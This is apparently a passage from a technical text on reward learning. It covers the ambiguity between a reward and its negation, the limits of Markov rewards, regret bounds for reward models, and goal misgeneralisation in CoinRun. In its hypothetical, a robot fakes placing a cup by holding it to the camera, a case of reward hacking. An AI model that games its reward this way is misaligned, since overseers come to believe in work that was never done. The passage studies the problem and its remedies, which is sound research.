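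Reversing the person's wishes adds almost nothing to the program's length. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward before using p. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, so wanting the fruit bowl and hating it are about equally simple explanations of the person's behavior. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

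Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under at least one of R and −R is at least half the worst regret possible under R. Let V(π) be the value of the agent's policy π under R, and let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest values any policy can achieve under R. The regret is V_max − V(π) if the person's reward is R, and V(π) − V_min if it is −R. These add up to V_max − V_min, the worst regret possible under R, so they cannot both be less than half of it.

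The proposed remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they seem to share such assumptions. The maximum-entropy model already includes the assumption that better routes are more likely. That is reasonable for walking to a fruit bowl but less so for tasks where people make systematic mistakes. Words help only with a similar assumption, because speaking is also behaviour. In the mug example, "Stay away" narrows down the preference only if the person means what they say.

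### Instructions that no reward expresses

Even if we know exactly what a person wants, a reward may be unable to express it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier events. They defined a task as either a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of executions. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

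In a small example, a robot lays plates at a table with two places, x and y. It starts at x and alternates between them whatever it does. At each place it lays either a white plate (action a) or a blue one (action b). The instruction is "do the same in both", so the acceptable policies are aa and bb, where the first letter is the action at x and the second is the action at y.

With a Markov reward, the value of ab is

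r(x, a) + γr(y, b) + γ²r(x, a) + γ³r(y, b) + … = (r(x, a) + γr(y, b)) / (1 − γ²)

The other three policies have values of the same form. The choice at x contributes the same amount whatever the robot does at y, so

value(aa) + value(bb) = value(ab) + value(ba)

The values of aa and bb add up to the same total as the values of ab and ba, because each sum contains every reward exactly once. If aa and bb were both better than ab and ba, the first sum would be larger than the second, which is impossible. A designer can make white plates (aa) best by rewarding a at both places, but then bb ranks last, below ab and ba.

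Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must choose different actions in the two states. Another example of theirs is "always move the same direction" on a grid. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed even if the designer may also choose the discount.

Abel's team sampled sets of acceptable policies at random, typically in worlds with four states and three actions, and found that some of the sets had no suitable reward under nearly every condition. Sets of very different policies were harder to express, because a reward that makes two dissimilar policies optimal often makes mixtures of them optimal too.

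A program can detect when no reward fits the specification. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state and takes each action there, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single choice. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so requiring acceptable policies to have higher values than the others gives a set of linear inequalities. Standard methods can then find a reward that satisfies them or show that none exists.

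An obvious solution is to add memory to the state. If the state at y records the colour of the last plate, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel's restrictions apply to rewards defined on the same state space as the environment's dynamics, and adding memory changes that space.

Adding memory to the state makes the learning problem larger. Remembering the last ten choices between two plates multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Similarly, a reward model that scores a whole video can check conditions on the robot's history but has to learn from longer and more varied inputs.

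### Several aims, risk, and keeping options open

Another reply is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. Two are enough for the plates. If we ignore discounting, the first can give 1 for blue at x and 1 for white at y, and the second can give 1 for white at x and 1 for blue at y.

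| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aa (both white) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bb (both blue) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab (white, then blue) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ba (blue, then white) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Judging each policy by the lower of its two totals selects exactly the matching pairs. But the agent must then maximise the minimum of two sums, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single sum.

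Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that one reward can replace several only if the overall goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. This rules out most ways of maximising the worst result and most goals of the form "deliver the cups quickly, provided that breakages stay below a limit". With a weighted sum, enough extra speed would compensate for any number of broken cups.

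Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. They chose this definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others affects what the agent ends up doing. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward would always exist, as long as that policy is deterministic and doesn't depend on the past.

Risk aversion is also difficult to express as a reward. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky policy has the higher average, 5.5. A risk-averse person might instead compare the average square root of the total, which is about 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the risky one, and so prefer the safe policy.

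The square root of a total is not the sum of the square roots of the individual rewards. Earning 9 and then 16 gives a total of 25, whose square root is 5, but √9 + √16 = 7. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable executions the same way, one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. No Markov reward can therefore have the square root of the original total as its own total. The proof assumes a discount of at least 0.5, as is normal in practice. Adding memory works here too, though it enlarges the state. If the state includes the total so far, the designer can reward each increase in its square root.

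Their last class of tasks concerns what the agent could do, for example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it mustn't go through a door that locks behind it. For any one building, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalise them. No single reward works for every building, because a room with no way back in one may have an exit in another.

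This limit applies directly to any plan to learn a reward once and re-optimise it anywhere. Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for the tasks they studied, showing that each of several environments may have a suitable reward even though no single reward works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate propose changing the learning algorithm. Algorithms already exist for maximising one reward subject to a limit on another, for avoiding risk, and for some tasks that involve keeping options open. However, most methods that learn rewards from people fit a single Markov reward, so they may be used for goals that no such reward can express without anyone noticing.

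### Small average error and large regret

Even if a suitable reward exists and a model has learned it almost perfectly, a policy trained on that model can still be as bad as possible.

A hypothetical robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It succeeds in 10% of its recorded executions and achieves nothing in 89.5%. In the remaining 0.5%, it holds the cup close to the camera so that the cup appears to be on the shelf. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A reward model scores the first two outcomes correctly but gives the trick 1.5. Its average error over the recorded executions is 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075, yet the policy that scores highest under this model performs the trick every time and has a regret of 1, the maximum.

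Let ε be the average error and q the share of the rarest behaviour in the data. The errors on the best behaviour and on the one the model scores highest add up to at most ε/q, because a larger sum would push the average above ε. The model scores its top behaviour at least as high as the best one, so the regret is also at most ε/q.

A small enough error therefore guarantees a small regret, but how small the error must be depends on the data. When q is 0.5%, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0005. For any fixed error bound above zero, the trick can be made so rare that the model meets the bound and the resulting policy still has the maximum regret.

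The cause is a shift in the data. Researchers measure the error on recorded behaviour, but training then produces more of the behaviour that the model overrates, as in the drawer experiment.

The usual safeguard is *regularisation*, a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, such as the KL penalty from the drawer analysis. If the initial policy behaves as in the recordings, the same reweighting formula gives these results:

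| Strength of penalty (β) | Success | Trick | Nothing achieved | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 23% | 2% | 75% | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 24% | 11% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 1.44 |

A moderate penalty helps a lot, but no value of β gets the success rate above about 65%. A strong penalty keeps the trick rare, but only by keeping the robot close to its poor starting performance. The average score keeps rising even as the success rate collapses, so choosing β requires a separate measure of true success.

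The KL penalty is also surprisingly weak against rare behaviour. Always performing a behaviour whose initial share is q incurs a penalty of β · log(1/q), which is 5.3β for the trick. A trick 5,000 times rarer, occurring once in a million executions, incurs 13.8β, only 2.6 times as much. The penalty completely rules out only behaviour that the initial policy never produces.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that average error is the wrong measure for a reward model, because training uses the exponential of the reward. Weighting each error by how common the behaviour will become would be more informative.

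*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea during training. The method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to examples that the current policy has made more likely. At β = 0.25, the trick is 48 times as common as in the recordings, so each recorded example of it would count 48 times. The method improved language models that wrote summaries or acted as chatbots. It requires the original policy's probability of producing each example, and weighting can't help if the recordings contain no examples of the trick.

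New feedback can fill that gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects feedback on executions from two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the current reward. The second policy does whatever the current reward overrates, so people see that behavior when they give feedback. Under certain conditions, including that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the total regret stays within a constant factor of the bound for an earlier method that searches for the most informative pair of policies.

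### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a reward that is correct throughout training doesn't determine what the policy will do afterwards. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

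When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. If the agent had lost its ability to avoid obstacles, that would be a capability failure instead.

The reward was correct in every training level, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned exactly the same reward there, so training did not favor the first over the second. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, but here the policy resolves it, and inspecting the reward doesn't reveal which goal the policy learned.

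An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only partly overlaps with the intended one during training. In another game, the agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests after training, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

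Sometimes it isn't obvious which goal was intended. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training levels didn't specify which.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by the agent's behaviour, without making any claim about what happens inside the network. They compare how probable the agent's movements would be for an agent that maximises some reward and for an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the movements are better explained by reward maximisation and the true reward is low. The definition can therefore be used even if one objects that a network has no goals and that "running to the right" is just a description of its habits.

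Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further, but this works only if the designer thinks of moving the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a more systematic defence. Standard training maximises the average reward over the training levels. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of the levels, and the agent misses it there because it always runs to the end. Its average reward is then 0.1 below the maximum of 10. Training that stops a little short of the optimum may well produce this policy.

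*Minimax regret* training judges a policy by the level where its regret is largest. Here the agent loses all 10 points on the worst level, however rare such levels are, so even an approximate solution has to fetch the coin wherever it is. Using regret instead of reward also keeps impossible levels from dominating, because regret is zero when no policy can reach the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

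In experiments on procedurally generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralised. Agents trained with methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust, although these methods didn't always find the minimax solution. The guarantee also covers only the levels that the method can generate. If the coin is at the end of every such level, running to the right has no regret in any of them.
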